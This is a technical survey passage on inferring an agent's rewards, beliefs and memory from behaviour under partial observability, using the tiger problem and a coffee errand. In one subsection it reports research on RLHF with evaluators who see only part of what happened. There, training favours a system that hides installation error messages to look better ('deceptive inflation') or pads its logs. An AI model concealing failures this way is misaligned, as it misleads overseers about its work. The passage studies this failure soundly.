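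The last column could describe an agent with very different interests. It receives rewards for finding out where the tiger is and a penalty of 0.87 for opening the prize door. It opens the door anyway because that makes the tiger move, which gives it something new to find out. A potential of +H(b) gives the opposite description. The penalty for the first listen is then 1.42 instead of 1, so the agent appears to dislike information and to tolerate it for the sake of the prize.

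An observer who allows rewards to depend on beliefs therefore cannot tell from behaviour in this one environment whether the agent wants information or only uses it. The observer can still tell some agents apart. Suppose that instead of shaping, the agent gets 20(1 − H(b′)) at every step, with no later deduction. At a belief of 0.97, it expects about 16 from listening again and 6.68 from opening the door. Opening would also leave it with an even belief, so this agent listens forever.

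If the agent is optimal, a reward on hidden states could also explain that behaviour, since a penalty of 100 for opening either door also makes it listen forever. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities reveal more. Opening a door always leads to the same even belief, so the reward for opening stays linear in the belief, as a reward on hidden states requires, only if the potential is linear. But a linear potential leaves the reward for listening nonlinear. No reward on hidden states therefore gives this agent's exact probabilities, and the observer can conclude that its reward depends on what it believes.

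Objectives can also penalize the agent for what it knows. *Frugal inference for control* (2025) adds a penalty on the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which measures how much the belief reveals about the state. The penalty recurs at every step, so it is not potential shaping. The agent can also choose how precisely to update its belief, weighing the penalty on inference against the losses from acting on a vague belief. An observer who assumed that this agent always applied Bayes' rule in full would attribute to it more precise beliefs than it had chosen to form.

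### When the observer sees the tiger

In many experiments the observer knows the hidden state because they control it. Suppose the observer watches the optimal agent, sees where the tiger is, and assumes that the agent sees it too. The agent listens about 2.7 times for each door it opens, so 73% of its actions are listens, 26% open the prize door and just under 1% open the tiger's door.

The two sides are mirror images, so an agent that could see the tiger would have the same expected future rewards whatever it did next, and its choices would depend only on the immediate rewards. If the observer fits a soft-optimal policy with β = 1, listening appears to be worth ln(73/26) ≈ 1.0 more than opening the prize door, when it is actually worth 11 less. The prize door appears to be worth only 3.5 more than the tiger's door, when the real difference is 110. These errors arise because the observer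 assumes the agent listens because it likes listening, when it actually needs the information, and takes its occasional bad luck as evidence that it only weakly dislikes the tiger.

Knowing that the agent cannot see the tiger is not enough either, because it may be wrong about how well it hears. Consider two optimal agents:

- The first correctly believes that it hears the right side 85% of the time, and the tiger costs it only 20.
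- The second also hears the right side 85% of the time but believes that it does so 97% of the time, and the tiger costs it 100.

Both agents listen once and then open the opposite door. The second agent minds tigers as much as the agent in the original problem does, but it thinks the risk is 3% when it is really 15%. An observer who assumes that the second agent knows how accurate its hearing is will wrongly conclude that it does not mind tigers very much.

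### Inferring a reward when the agent's model is known

Choi and Kim avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agent is optimal and that the observer knows its model of the environment. The observer sees either the agent's policy or its actions and observations, and can therefore compute the agent's belief at every step with the same formula the agent uses. Only the reward, which depends on the hidden state and the action, is unknown.

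When the observer has the policy, Choi and Kim represent it as a finite state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. The optimal policy for the tiger problem needs five nodes, one for each belief the agent visits. With the policy fixed, the value of each pair of node and hidden state comes from a system of linear equations and is linear in the unknown reward. The observer can therefore use a linear inequality to require that another policy does no better. But there are too many other policies and beliefs to check them all, and solving a partially observable problem even once is hard, so the method relies on approximations.

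One application is a telephone system that has to infer what a caller wants. Designers can use recorded conversations to estimate how callers behave and how often the system misrecognises their speech. The reward has to balance success, failure and the penalty for asking another question, and designers usually tune it by hand until the system behaves acceptably. Here the designers have the model that the system uses, but an animal or a person may use a different model from the one a researcher assumes.

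### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both the agent's reward and its beliefs about how the environment works. The short-sighted reward (1/β) log π(a | s) shows this, because the transition probabilities do not appear in it. An agent with this reward behaves in the observed way whatever it believes about the consequences of its actions.

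Rawat and Rust make the same point by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, behaviour provides |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. By their count, the discount rate, the rewards and the beliefs about transitions contain 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknown numbers. For the coffee errand, with its four augmented states and two actions, behaviour provides 4 numbers and there are 37 unknowns.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption that people often fail to meet, and they cite laboratory experiments in which subjects chose suboptimally because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. They also point out that inference methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, make the assumption implicitly.

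If the reward is known, the observer can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the observer can then infer from the serves how players think the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. The study attributes the players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. That conclusion depends on the assumed reward, because a player who cared about saving energy would look like one with mistaken beliefs.

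*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) estimates an agent's reward and its model of the task together. It assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task and plans well, but may have the wrong numbers in its model. A small set of parameters describes the reward and the model, and the method looks for the values that make the observed actions most likely. The observer can't see the agent's beliefs, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them with the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit the actions better.

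Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that moves between two food boxes and a resting place. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether there is any. The reward is 1 for a meal, −0.3 for pressing the button that opens a box, −0.2 for each move and 0.2 for resting. They gave the animal a mistaken model. In the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1.

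From 5,000 steps of observations and actions, the method recovered parameters close to the animal's own, and its estimates of the animal's beliefs correlated strongly with the actual beliefs. But the remaining errors offset each other. The method overestimated how often the animal assumed food appeared, underestimated how often it assumed food disappeared, and overestimated the penalty for pressing the button. An animal that expected more food would open the boxes more often unless opening them carried a larger penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them.

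They also simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between button presses. This shows both that the model reproduces the behaviour and that behaviour changes little when a mistake about beliefs and a mistake about costs offset each other.

*Inverse Rational Control* and its early successors were tested only on agents that fit their assumptions. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) again recovered the internal model and reward of simulated foragers, but added evidence from inside the agent. According to a talk by Pitkow, the agent was an artificial neural network trained on a foraging task. The researchers inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, then looked for them in the network's activity and found how it represented and updated them. Such evidence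 can help when two combinations of beliefs and costs lead to nearly the same actions.

In the experiments on food boxes, the observer saw everything the agent saw. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) considers an observer who sees the true state and the actions but not the noisy observations that reached the agent. To judge a set of parameters, this observer has to consider every sequence of observations the agent might have had, weighted by its probability given the true state. If the tiger is on the left and the optimal agent opens the left-hand door after two listens, it must have heard the tiger on the right both times. The observer can therefore infer that the agent gave the wrong side a probability of 0.97, and need not conclude that the agent wanted to meet the tiger.

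The 2020 paper of the same title describes how to do this when states and actions are continuous. The researchers first train a set of controllers for the whole range of possible parameters, then search for the parameters whose controller best explains the data. The method recovered the known parameters of a simulated agent. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022) models people who follow a target on a screen with a cursor. Here too, the researcher knows exactly where both are, while the subject has only an uncertain impression of them. A subject might follow the target sluggishly because of poor eyesight, a dislike of effort or a wrong idea of how the target moves, so the model has a separate parameter for each.

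| Approach | What the observer sees | What the observer assumes | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | the policy, or observations and actions | an optimal agent with a known model | reward on hidden states and actions |
| Tennis study | serves and scores | a known reward and a restricted form of belief | beliefs about the effects of serves |
| Wu and colleagues | observations and actions | a near-optimal agent that knows the structure of the task | rewards, costs and the agent's assumed rates |
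| Continuous inverse rational control | true states and actions | an agent that plans well within a known family of models | reward, assumed dynamics and beliefs over time |
| Continuous psychophysics | true positions and movements | a known form of cost and internal model | effort cost, perceptual uncertainty and errors in the internal model |

The approaches that infer both beliefs and rewards rely on a small number of parameters. In Wu and colleagues' model, pressing a button has the same cost whatever the animal believes about the food. If that cost could vary with the belief, the observer could again choose a potential for every belief. The animal's reluctance to open a box could then come from low expectations or from a higher cost at those beliefs.

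Rawat and Rust also describe models of rational inattention, in which the agent decides how much information to gather before it acts, and gathering information has a cost. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) used such a model to infer a reward and a cost of attention from comments on YouTube. In a one-off choice, if the cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, the agent's choice probabilities can have the soft-optimal form. Apparent randomness could therefore come from an agent deciding that more information was not worth the cost, as well as from an entropy bonus or something the observer did not record.

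## When observer and agent use different states

In the tiger problem, the agent could not see something that mattered to it. An observer and an agent can also use different states when nothing is hidden, because they keep track of different parts of the past. In the coffee errand, both can see the rooms, but the observer may record less than the agent's choices depend on, more than they depend on, or the same information under another name.

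### An observer who leaves out the memory

Let the agent's choices depend on the base state s and a memory state m, while the observer writes down only base states and actions. If the agent was in s with memory m on N(s, m) occasions, it took action a on about N(s, m) π(a | s, m) of them. The observer cannot separate these occasions by m, so the frequencies in the log follow an averaged policy:

π̄(a | s) = Σₘ w(m | s) π(a | s, m),  w(m | s) = N(s, m) / Σₘ′ N(s, m′)

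The weight w(m | s) is the share of visits to s on which the agent had memory m. It depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment, because both affect where the agent goes.

In the hall, both weights are ½ for the optimal errand agent, which gives the even split described earlier. In the end rooms, the agent never stays. A reward that ignores coffee, giving −1 for staying put and 0 for everything else, explains this record perfectly. Every policy that keeps moving is optimal for that reward, so an agent with that reward might well choose between the two directions in the hall at random, with equal probability.

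No reward on the rooms can do better, because none of them can tell the agent from a memoryless copy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the occupancy measure of a policy, which gives the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each step. Multiplying these numbers by the rewards and adding up gives the expected return. Now compute the weights w from discounted visits instead of plain counts, and let ρ(s) be the discounted number of visits to s. If the base dynamics are Markov, then

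ρ(s′) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s) π̄(a | s) τ(s′ | s, a)

This holds for both the agent and a memoryless copy that follows π̄. The equation has only one solution, so the agent takes each step as often as the copy does, and the two earn the same return under every reward defined on the rooms.

A copy that tosses a fair coin in the hall spends half its time there and a quarter in each end room, just like the agent. The errand's own reward still distinguishes the two, because the agent delivers a cup every four steps and the copy delivers one only every eight steps on average.

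### Why the fit gives no warning

Over a long run, the soft-optimal agent with β = 5 and γ = 0.9 has coffee on 49% of its visits to the hall, so the observer sees it go to the office about 0.49 × 94% + 0.51 × 10% ≈ 51% of the time. The observer then has to fix one reward in each room. With the anchors that recovered the original reward when the state included the coffee bit, the observer gets this:

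| Step | Recorded frequency | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen, move to the hall | 78% | 0.390 |
| kitchen, stay | 22% | 0 |
| hall, to the office | 51% | 0.445 |
| hall, to the kitchen | 49% | 0 |
| office, move to the hall | 72% | −0.110 |
| office, stay | 28% | 0 |

A soft-optimal agent with these rewards produces all six frequencies exactly. It appears to like leaving the kitchen and heading for the office, and to slightly dislike leaving the office. But a new agent trained to be optimal for the inferred reward would walk in and out of the kitchen forever and never deliver a cup. This is because, from the hall, a trip to the kitchen and back is worth 0.9 × 0.390 = 0.351, while a trip to the office and back is worth 0.445 − 0.9 × 0.110 = 0.346.

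The perfect fit is guaranteed, because Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first estimates the policy from the data, then computes a reward from it. If the assumed model of the agent is wrong, this reward is still well defined but may not be the one the agent was pursuing. Both stages would work as intended on a log of rooms, but more data would make the six inferred rewards more precise without bringing them closer to the errand's reward.

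A policy that never takes some action does not strictly fit the soft-optimal model, but even this mismatch gives the observer little warning. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as having a small positive probability, and a large enough penalty for staying put makes that probability arbitrarily small.

### Checking whether the past still matters

The observer can find the problem by looking at the order of events. If the recorded state contains everything the agent's choices depend on, then

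P(aₜ | sₜ, everything recorded before) = P(aₜ | sₜ)

In the errand example, this fails in the hall, where the agent's choice depends strongly on which room it has just left. The observer can discover this dependence from the log of rooms alone, as long as the log is still in order and hasn't been reduced to a table of frequencies.

A few visits are enough to tell the two descriptions apart. An observer who knows only the averaged policy has almost one bit of uncertainty about each choice in the hall. Knowing the previous room as well reduces this to about 0.40 bits, a gain of 0.60 bits per choice. After 20 choices, the description that includes the previous room typically makes the observed sequence about 4,000 times as probable as the averaged policy does. If the agent is optimal, the averaged policy gives each option a probability of one half, even though the previous room is enough to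 predict every choice.

In general, it is harder to know where to look, because the relevant event might lie any number of steps back. The observer can add a candidate memory to the state and repeat the check. If earlier events still help to predict the next action, something is missing from the state.

Such a dependence can also arise without memory. Suppose a log mixes the unlabelled movements of two agents, one who prefers the office and one who prefers the kitchen. Earlier choices then help to predict the next one, because they are evidence of which agent is moving. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and note that lasting differences between travellers make repeated trips correlated. They also list omitted memory, habitual plans and unobserved information among the things that can make a state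 insufficient. A state that is sufficient for predicting which road a driver takes next may not be sufficient for predicting a day's activities, which also depend on the time left and earlier commitments. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb other omissions too, such as congestion or routes that were not available.

An incomplete state can also pass the check. If the missing factor is drawn independently at every step, like the random shocks in the economists' models, the past doesn't help predict it and the observer sees only noise. If the reward depends on a memory that doesn't affect the agent's choices, the behaviour can't reveal that dependence.

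### An observer who records too much

Suppose a colleague switches the hall lamp on and off, so that at each step it is on with probability ½, regardless of what happened before. The agent ignores the lamp. An observer who records it along with the room and the coffee has eight states instead of four, so the potential has eight free numbers instead of four.

Let the potential be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The expected discounted potential at the next step is 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, so shaping adds an average of 0.45 to the reward when the lamp is off and 0.45 − 1 = −0.55 when it is on. The agent cannot influence the lamp, so its behaviour stays the same, but the observer could still report that the agent dislikes the light.

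If rewards can depend on the next state, the lamp also makes S′-redistribution possible on steps that actually occur, because each action now has two outcomes, one with the lamp on and one with it off. A delivery might earn 2 if the lamp is on when the agent arrives and 0 if it is off, which keeps the average at 1. The result of Skalse and colleagues on soft-optimal policies implies that the behaviour fits all such rewards equally well. With 8 states, 2 actions per state and 2 outcomes per action, there are 32 rewards. The policy fixes only 8 combinations of them, which leaves 24 free numbers, compared with 4 for the observer without the lamp.

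This matters to someone who reads the reward as a list of things the agent cares about. That observer can check whether the agent ever behaves differently when the lamp is on. If it does not, the class contains a reward without the lamp, and it is reasonable to prefer that reward because it is simpler, though the data do not require this choice.

Real records often include irrelevant details and omit relevant ones, and the combination can be worse than either. Suppose the observer records the room and the lamp but not the coffee, and the colleague tends to switch the lamp on when the agent comes out of the kitchen. The lamp is then on for 80% of the hall visits with coffee and 20% of those without, so the weights in the averaged policy depend on the lamp. When the lamp is on, the optimal errand agent has coffee 80% of the time and so goes to the office 80% of the time. When the lamp is off,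 the agent goes there only 20% of the time. Any reward that fits these frequencies must depend on the lamp, although the agent has never noticed it. The previous room still improves the predictions, so the check for missing memory also works here.

### Two names for the same memory

One observer might add a bit for whether the agent is carrying coffee, and another might record the last end room it visited. The two descriptions divide the reachable histories into the same four groups and differ only in what they call them. (An agent that starts in the hall has not visited an end room yet. Since it starts without coffee, the second observer has to count it as having come from the office.)

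A reward can be translated from one description to the other by giving each renamed state the reward of the original. The probabilities of moving between groups stay the same, so the Q-values satisfy the same recursion and the soft-optimal policies agree. Potentials translate in the same way, so the members of the two reward equivalence classes correspond one to one. The errand's reward is for delivering coffee in one description and for entering the office after the kitchen in the other. Behaviour in this building cannot favour either reading, but behaviour in a changed building could, for example if somebody drank the coffee on the way.

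A memory can be sufficient and still distinguish more states than necessary. The room the agent was in one step earlier also determines whether it has coffee, but remembering that room splits the kitchen into two states, depending on whether the agent has just arrived or has stayed there, and splits the office in the same way. That makes six states once the agent has taken a step, which gives the observer two more free numbers than the errand requires.

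A match also has to hold on every reachable history, not only on those the agent produces. An observer whose state includes a clock but not coffee could fit the optimal agent's regular loop from a known start. Watching the soft-optimal agent would reveal the difference, because that agent sometimes stays in an end room or turns back, after which the time no longer determines the coffee status.

### How much error in the model the inference tolerates

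Leaving out a memory is one way to model the agent wrongly. Skalse and Abate give a general account of such errors. The observer assumes that the agent turns rewards into behaviour according to a function f, but the agent follows a different function g. The model f is robust to this mistake if every reward the observer might infer is close enough to the true one, for instance because both have the same optimal policies. Robustness also requires that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that the inferred rewards would be close enough to the true one if f were correct.

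Their results depend on the model and on what counts as close enough:

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | tolerates no error | not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | tolerates any model in which every action has positive probability and the optimal actions are the likeliest | tolerates only a wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | tolerates some errors, with no simple description | tolerates only a wrong β |

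The Boltzmann-rational agent resembles the soft-optimal one, but its choice probabilities come from the ordinary optimal Q-function, which has no entropy bonus for later steps. The averaged policy falls outside even the generous tolerance in the first column, because its most likely action in the hall is the same with or without coffee, while the optimal action depends on whether the agent has coffee.

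Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the states and actions, since a policy is defined on them, but one of their lemmas also applies to missing memory. If two rewards produce the same data but are not close enough to each other, no model of the agent is robust for those data. A soft-optimal errand agent produces the room frequencies in the table above, and so does a soft-optimal agent that really has the inferred rewards. The two rewards have different optimal policies, so even with a better theory of how agents choose, the observer could not tell them apart from room frequencies alone. The observer needs the order of events or a record of the coffee.

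If the memory affects the dynamics, leaving it out also gives the observer the wrong transition probabilities. With delayed actions, for example, the next room depends on a queue that the observer has not recorded. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the dynamics or the discount rate removes any useful guarantee for all three models. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, the greatest possible difference. With such an error, no error bound below 0.5 can hold, and rewards at that distance are nearly unrelated. For the discount rate, the result assumes only that some action affects what happens next.

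An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by the potential-shaping term 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the agent actually discounts by 0.9, this term is ordinary shaping plus 0.01Φ(s′). Let Φ be 500 in the hall with coffee and 0 elsewhere. The additional 0.01Φ(s′) then gives the agent a bonus of 5 whenever it leaves the kitchen with coffee, which is much more than the reward for a delivery. The best policy at the agent's actual discount rate would be to keep going back to the kitchen, but the observer cannot rule this reward out from the data.

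The theorem is about the worst reward in the class. With the correct anchors, the observer does much better. For the soft-optimal errand agent, assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 raises the inferred reward for a delivery from 1 to about 1.05 and moves every other reward by less than 0.06. The theorem therefore allows good results, but they depend on anchors that the observer cannot confirm from behaviour.

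Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The proof uses rewards close to zero. For example, an agent that gets 0.001 for a delivery and one that loses 0.001 behave almost identically, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate consider such weak rewards unlikely in practice and discuss excluding them. They leave partial observability and non-Markov dynamics to later work.

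### Elapsed time as a hidden memory

A state can lack needed memory because of how the agent discounts future rewards. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership and k = 1. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results one step later gives 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

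What the agent does about this depends on its type:

- A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

Only the resolute agent needs to remember how much time has passed. Suppose some resolute agents start with a free membership. They are in the same state as resolute agents that have just bought one, but no time has passed for them, so they value exercising at −1 and go home. The buyers made their purchase one step earlier, so they still value exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and exercise. An observer without a clock who watched equal numbers of both would see members exercise half the time, just as the errand agent turns towards the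 office half the time in the room log.

Adding the elapsed time t to the state solves this. If every run ends, the resolute agent is an ordinary undiscounted agent whose reward at time t is R(s, a, s′)/(1 + t). As with any added memory, the observer then has to allow for potentials that depend on time, unless they also assume that R doesn't depend on time. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards fit a resolute agent, because its policy can change with time.

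The other two types have exact answers. If the agent chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value, its behaviour determines the reward up to changes that subtract the same amount Φ(s) from every Q-value in state s. This again leaves one free number per state, but the new reward has no simple formula and has to be computed backwards from the end of the run.

That ambiguity matters when someone wants to use the reward for an agent with a different discount function. Let d(t) be the weight of a reward t steps away. Skalse and Abate show that if d(1)/d(0) differs from γ, then for every reward there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. This holds in every environment where runs end and actions can affect which state comes next. The gym agent's ratio is ½, so the result applies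 to γ = 0.9. Even with unlimited data and a correct model of a hyperbolic discounter, an observer may therefore be unable to work out what the same person would do if they were consistent over time. Skalse and Abate did not study what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of behaviour, and a learning algorithm infers from their choices what to train an AI system to do. The algorithm is the observer, and the human evaluator is the agent whose reward it tries to infer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see less than the algorithm assumes. The lamp was a harmless extra detail because the errand agent did not care about it, whereas these evaluators care about things they cannot see.

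In their model, an evaluator sees a sequence of observations o and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of states s that might lie behind it. If G(s) is the return that the evaluator would give to s, the behaviour appears to be worth

(BG)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The evaluator prefers one sequence to another with a probability that depends on the difference between these values, just as someone comparing returns directly would. An algorithm that assumes evaluators see everything treats BG as the true return, so it trains the system to look good to them.

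In one example, the system has to install two software packages, and the evaluator reads only a log. The system can hide any error messages from the second installation. A log that doesn't mention the second package could mean that the installation failed and the system hid the errors, or that it never tried. If the evaluator thinks the first explanation unlikely, training favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the system scores better by making evaluators overestimate it more. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the system produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. A sceptical evaluator assumes that the system did nothing if there is no message, so training favours the long log. This is overjustification, where the system gives up real value so that evaluators underestimate it less.

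Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if one policy looks best to the evaluator but is not optimal, and another is optimal but does not look best, then the first shows at least one of these two failures relative to the second. An evaluator who knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly could estimate its expected return without seeing anything, so there would be no gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is.

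Even if the algorithm knows what the evaluator sees and believes, several return functions may explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Suppose an evaluator watches the coffee errand on a camera that does not show whether the cup is full, and always believes that half the cups are full. An evaluator who values a full cup at 1 and an empty one at 0 gives the same feedback as one who values both at ½, or one who values an empty cup at 1 and a full one at 0. The system can see into the cup, so its behaviour can depend heavily on which of these return functions the algorithm picks.

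In general, the feedback determines G only up to a constant and any change G′ that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form and is itself the return of some reward on the states. Lang and colleagues write the set of such changes as ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns. They contrast these changes with potential shaping, which in their setting changes all returns by the same constant and never affects the optimal policy. Adding a nonzero G′ from this set alters some returns relative to others, so it can make a different policy optimal.

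Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators on two settings of each installation example. The standard algorithm found the optimal policy in none of the four cases, and an algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The second algorithm succeeded in both settings of the second example, where the feedback determined the return completely. In the first example, where the feedback did not fully determine the return, it hid errors in one setting and found the optimal policy in the other, a success that Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

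The beliefs an algorithm assumes will rarely match the evaluator's exactly. Another theorem by Lang and colleagues shows that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's result for dynamics and discount rates, because it assumes that the correct model determines the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues see a more basic difficulty in practice, which is that people in a complex environment do not form beliefs about the whole state. They suggest modelling what an evaluator expects about the few features that matter to the reward, though someone then has to decide which features those are.

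## Inferring the memory together with the reward

So far the observer has either known which memory to add to the state or had to guess it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers the memory from behaviour. The agent chooses actions based on its base state and the memory state of a reward machine. The observer sees the base states, the actions and a label for each base state, but not the memory or the rewards. A label is a property that matters to the task, such as the room a grid cell is in. The machine reads the label of every base state the agent enters, including the first one. In the coffee errand, the three rooms can serve as the labels.

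### Different choices imply different memories

The observer cannot write the agent's policy as π(a | s, m), because m is hidden. Shehab and colleagues use a prefix tree policy instead, which gives the probability of each action for every base state and every sequence of labels that can lead there. If m(σ) is the memory state that the machine reaches after reading the sequence σ, then

π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, m(σ))

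The soft-optimal errand agent in the earlier table goes from the hall to the office with probability 94% after "kitchen, hall" and 10% after "office, hall".

These two sequences end in the same room, but the agent chooses differently after them, so they must have led to different memory states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. If the agent chooses the same way after two sequences, however, they may still have led to different memory states.

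Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if their soft-optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. If both machines have only one memory state, policy equivalence is the same as ordinary reward equivalence for soft-optimal policies. With more memory states, policy-equivalent machines can differ in their rewards, their memory updates, or both. Policy equivalence depends on the environment and its labels, because a difference that appears only after sequences that cannot occur there does not affect behaviour.

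### Searching for the machine

Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. Each variable represents one combination of a memory state, a label and a next memory state, and it is true if reading that label moves the machine from the first state to the second. Two memory states and three labels give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 variables. The conditions are that each pair of memory state and label leads to exactly one next memory state, and that the two sequences in every negative example end in different memory states. The algorithm starts with one memory state and adds another whenever a solver finds no solution, so it returns a machine with as few memory states as possible.

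For the errand, one memory state is too few, because "kitchen, hall" and "office, hall" would then end in the same one. Suppose the observer allows two and uses all sequences of up to three rooms. One machine that still fits remembers only whether the agent has ever been in the kitchen. The longer sequence "kitchen, hall, office, hall" rules it out, because the agent then heads for the kitchen 90% of the time. Exactly two machines remain. Both start in memory state 1 and update it as follows:

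| Room the agent enters | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | goes to state 2 | goes to state 2 |
| office | goes to state 1 | goes to state 1 |
| hall | keeps its state | switches to the other state |

The first machine is the coffee bit. In the second, state 1 means the agent has coffee if it is in the hall and has none if it is in the office. Both machines separate the same four augmented states. If the agent could wait in the hall, the second machine would switch back and forth between its states while the agent's choices stayed the same, and the observer could reject that machine.

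Once the algorithm has found a machine, it computes the rewards with a method that Shehab and colleagues published in 2024. They usually let the reward depend only on the memory state before the step and the label of the next base state. This leaves fewer free potentials than if the reward could depend on the full augmented state. For the first machine, the potential must be the same in every room where the agent has coffee and the same in every room where it has none, so there are two free numbers instead of four. A potential of 1 for having coffee then gives a reward of 0.9 for collecting a cup, −0.1 for each further step with it, and 0 for delivering it.

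The second machine cannot represent the original reward. Delivering a cup and staying in the office are both steps into the office from memory state 1, so the machine must reward them equally. But it can represent the shaped reward from the earlier table, which rewards the agent for leaving the kitchen with coffee. So choosing between the two machines also means choosing between different descriptions of what the agent wants.

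An optional condition, that the machine be non-stuttering, settles this case. It means that if a label has just moved the machine into a memory state, the machine stays there when the label repeats. The second machine violates this condition in the hall. The condition makes sense if it does not matter how long the agent spends on each part of a task, but it would exclude a task such as waiting in the office for exactly three steps.

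Finding the memory requires less than finding the reward. Only the last step of the method uses the transition probabilities and assumes that the agent is soft-optimal. The earlier steps require only that the agent's choices depend on its base state and on a finite memory that the labels update. An observer can therefore find the right memory even with a wrong theory of how the agent turns rewards into actions.

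### How long the sequences have to be

The prefix tree policy covers sequences of any length, but the observer can only use finitely many of them. Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the policy for all sequences of up to

(number of base states) × (largest possible number of memory states)²

labels. The machine that the algorithm finds is then policy-equivalent to the agent's own.

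To see why, we can run the agent's true machine and a candidate machine side by side on the same sequence. The formula bounds the number of combined states, each made up of the base state and the two machines' memory states. The candidate fails on a pair of sequences if it merges them although the agent chooses differently after them. Any sequence longer than the bound must repeat a combined state, and the observer can cut out the steps between the repeats without changing the final combined state. Repeating these cuts brings any failing pair within the bound, and the candidate still fails on the shortened pair. So a candidate that passes every test within the bound will never fail a longer one.

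For the errand, the guarantee requires sequences of up to 3 × 2² = 12 rooms, although four were enough. The gap is much larger in the main experiment of Shehab and colleagues, where an agent must patrol four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells and earns 1 for each completed round. With at most four memory states, the guaranteed length is 16 × 4² = 256, but sequences of up to six labels left only six solutions. These differed only in the names of the three memory states other than the initial one, so the observer had found the memory.

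The non-stuttering condition makes this search much smaller because the observer can drop negative examples that differ from others only in immediate repeats of a label. In the patrol task, it reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The environment also affects how much data the observer needs. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the shortest sequence that reached the last stage grew from three labels to five, and they used sequences of up to nine labels to recover the machine.

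### When the smallest machine merges success and failure

Shehab and colleagues also tried tasks with three coloured blocks on three piles, which have 60 possible configurations. In one task, the agent had to build three configurations in order, and the method recovered the task's machine up to renaming.

In another task, the agent received 1 at every step after it built two configurations in order without passing through a forbidden one. If it passed through the forbidden configuration first, it received 0.2 once and then nothing. The agent's machine had four memory states, including one for lasting success and one for lasting failure. The agent acted at random in both of these states because its actions there did not affect its reward.

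Sequences of up to eight labels therefore fit a smaller machine with three memory states, in which success and failure are the same state. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four memory states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same data. The smallest machine differed from the agent's own, and the observer had no way to pick the right one from the others.

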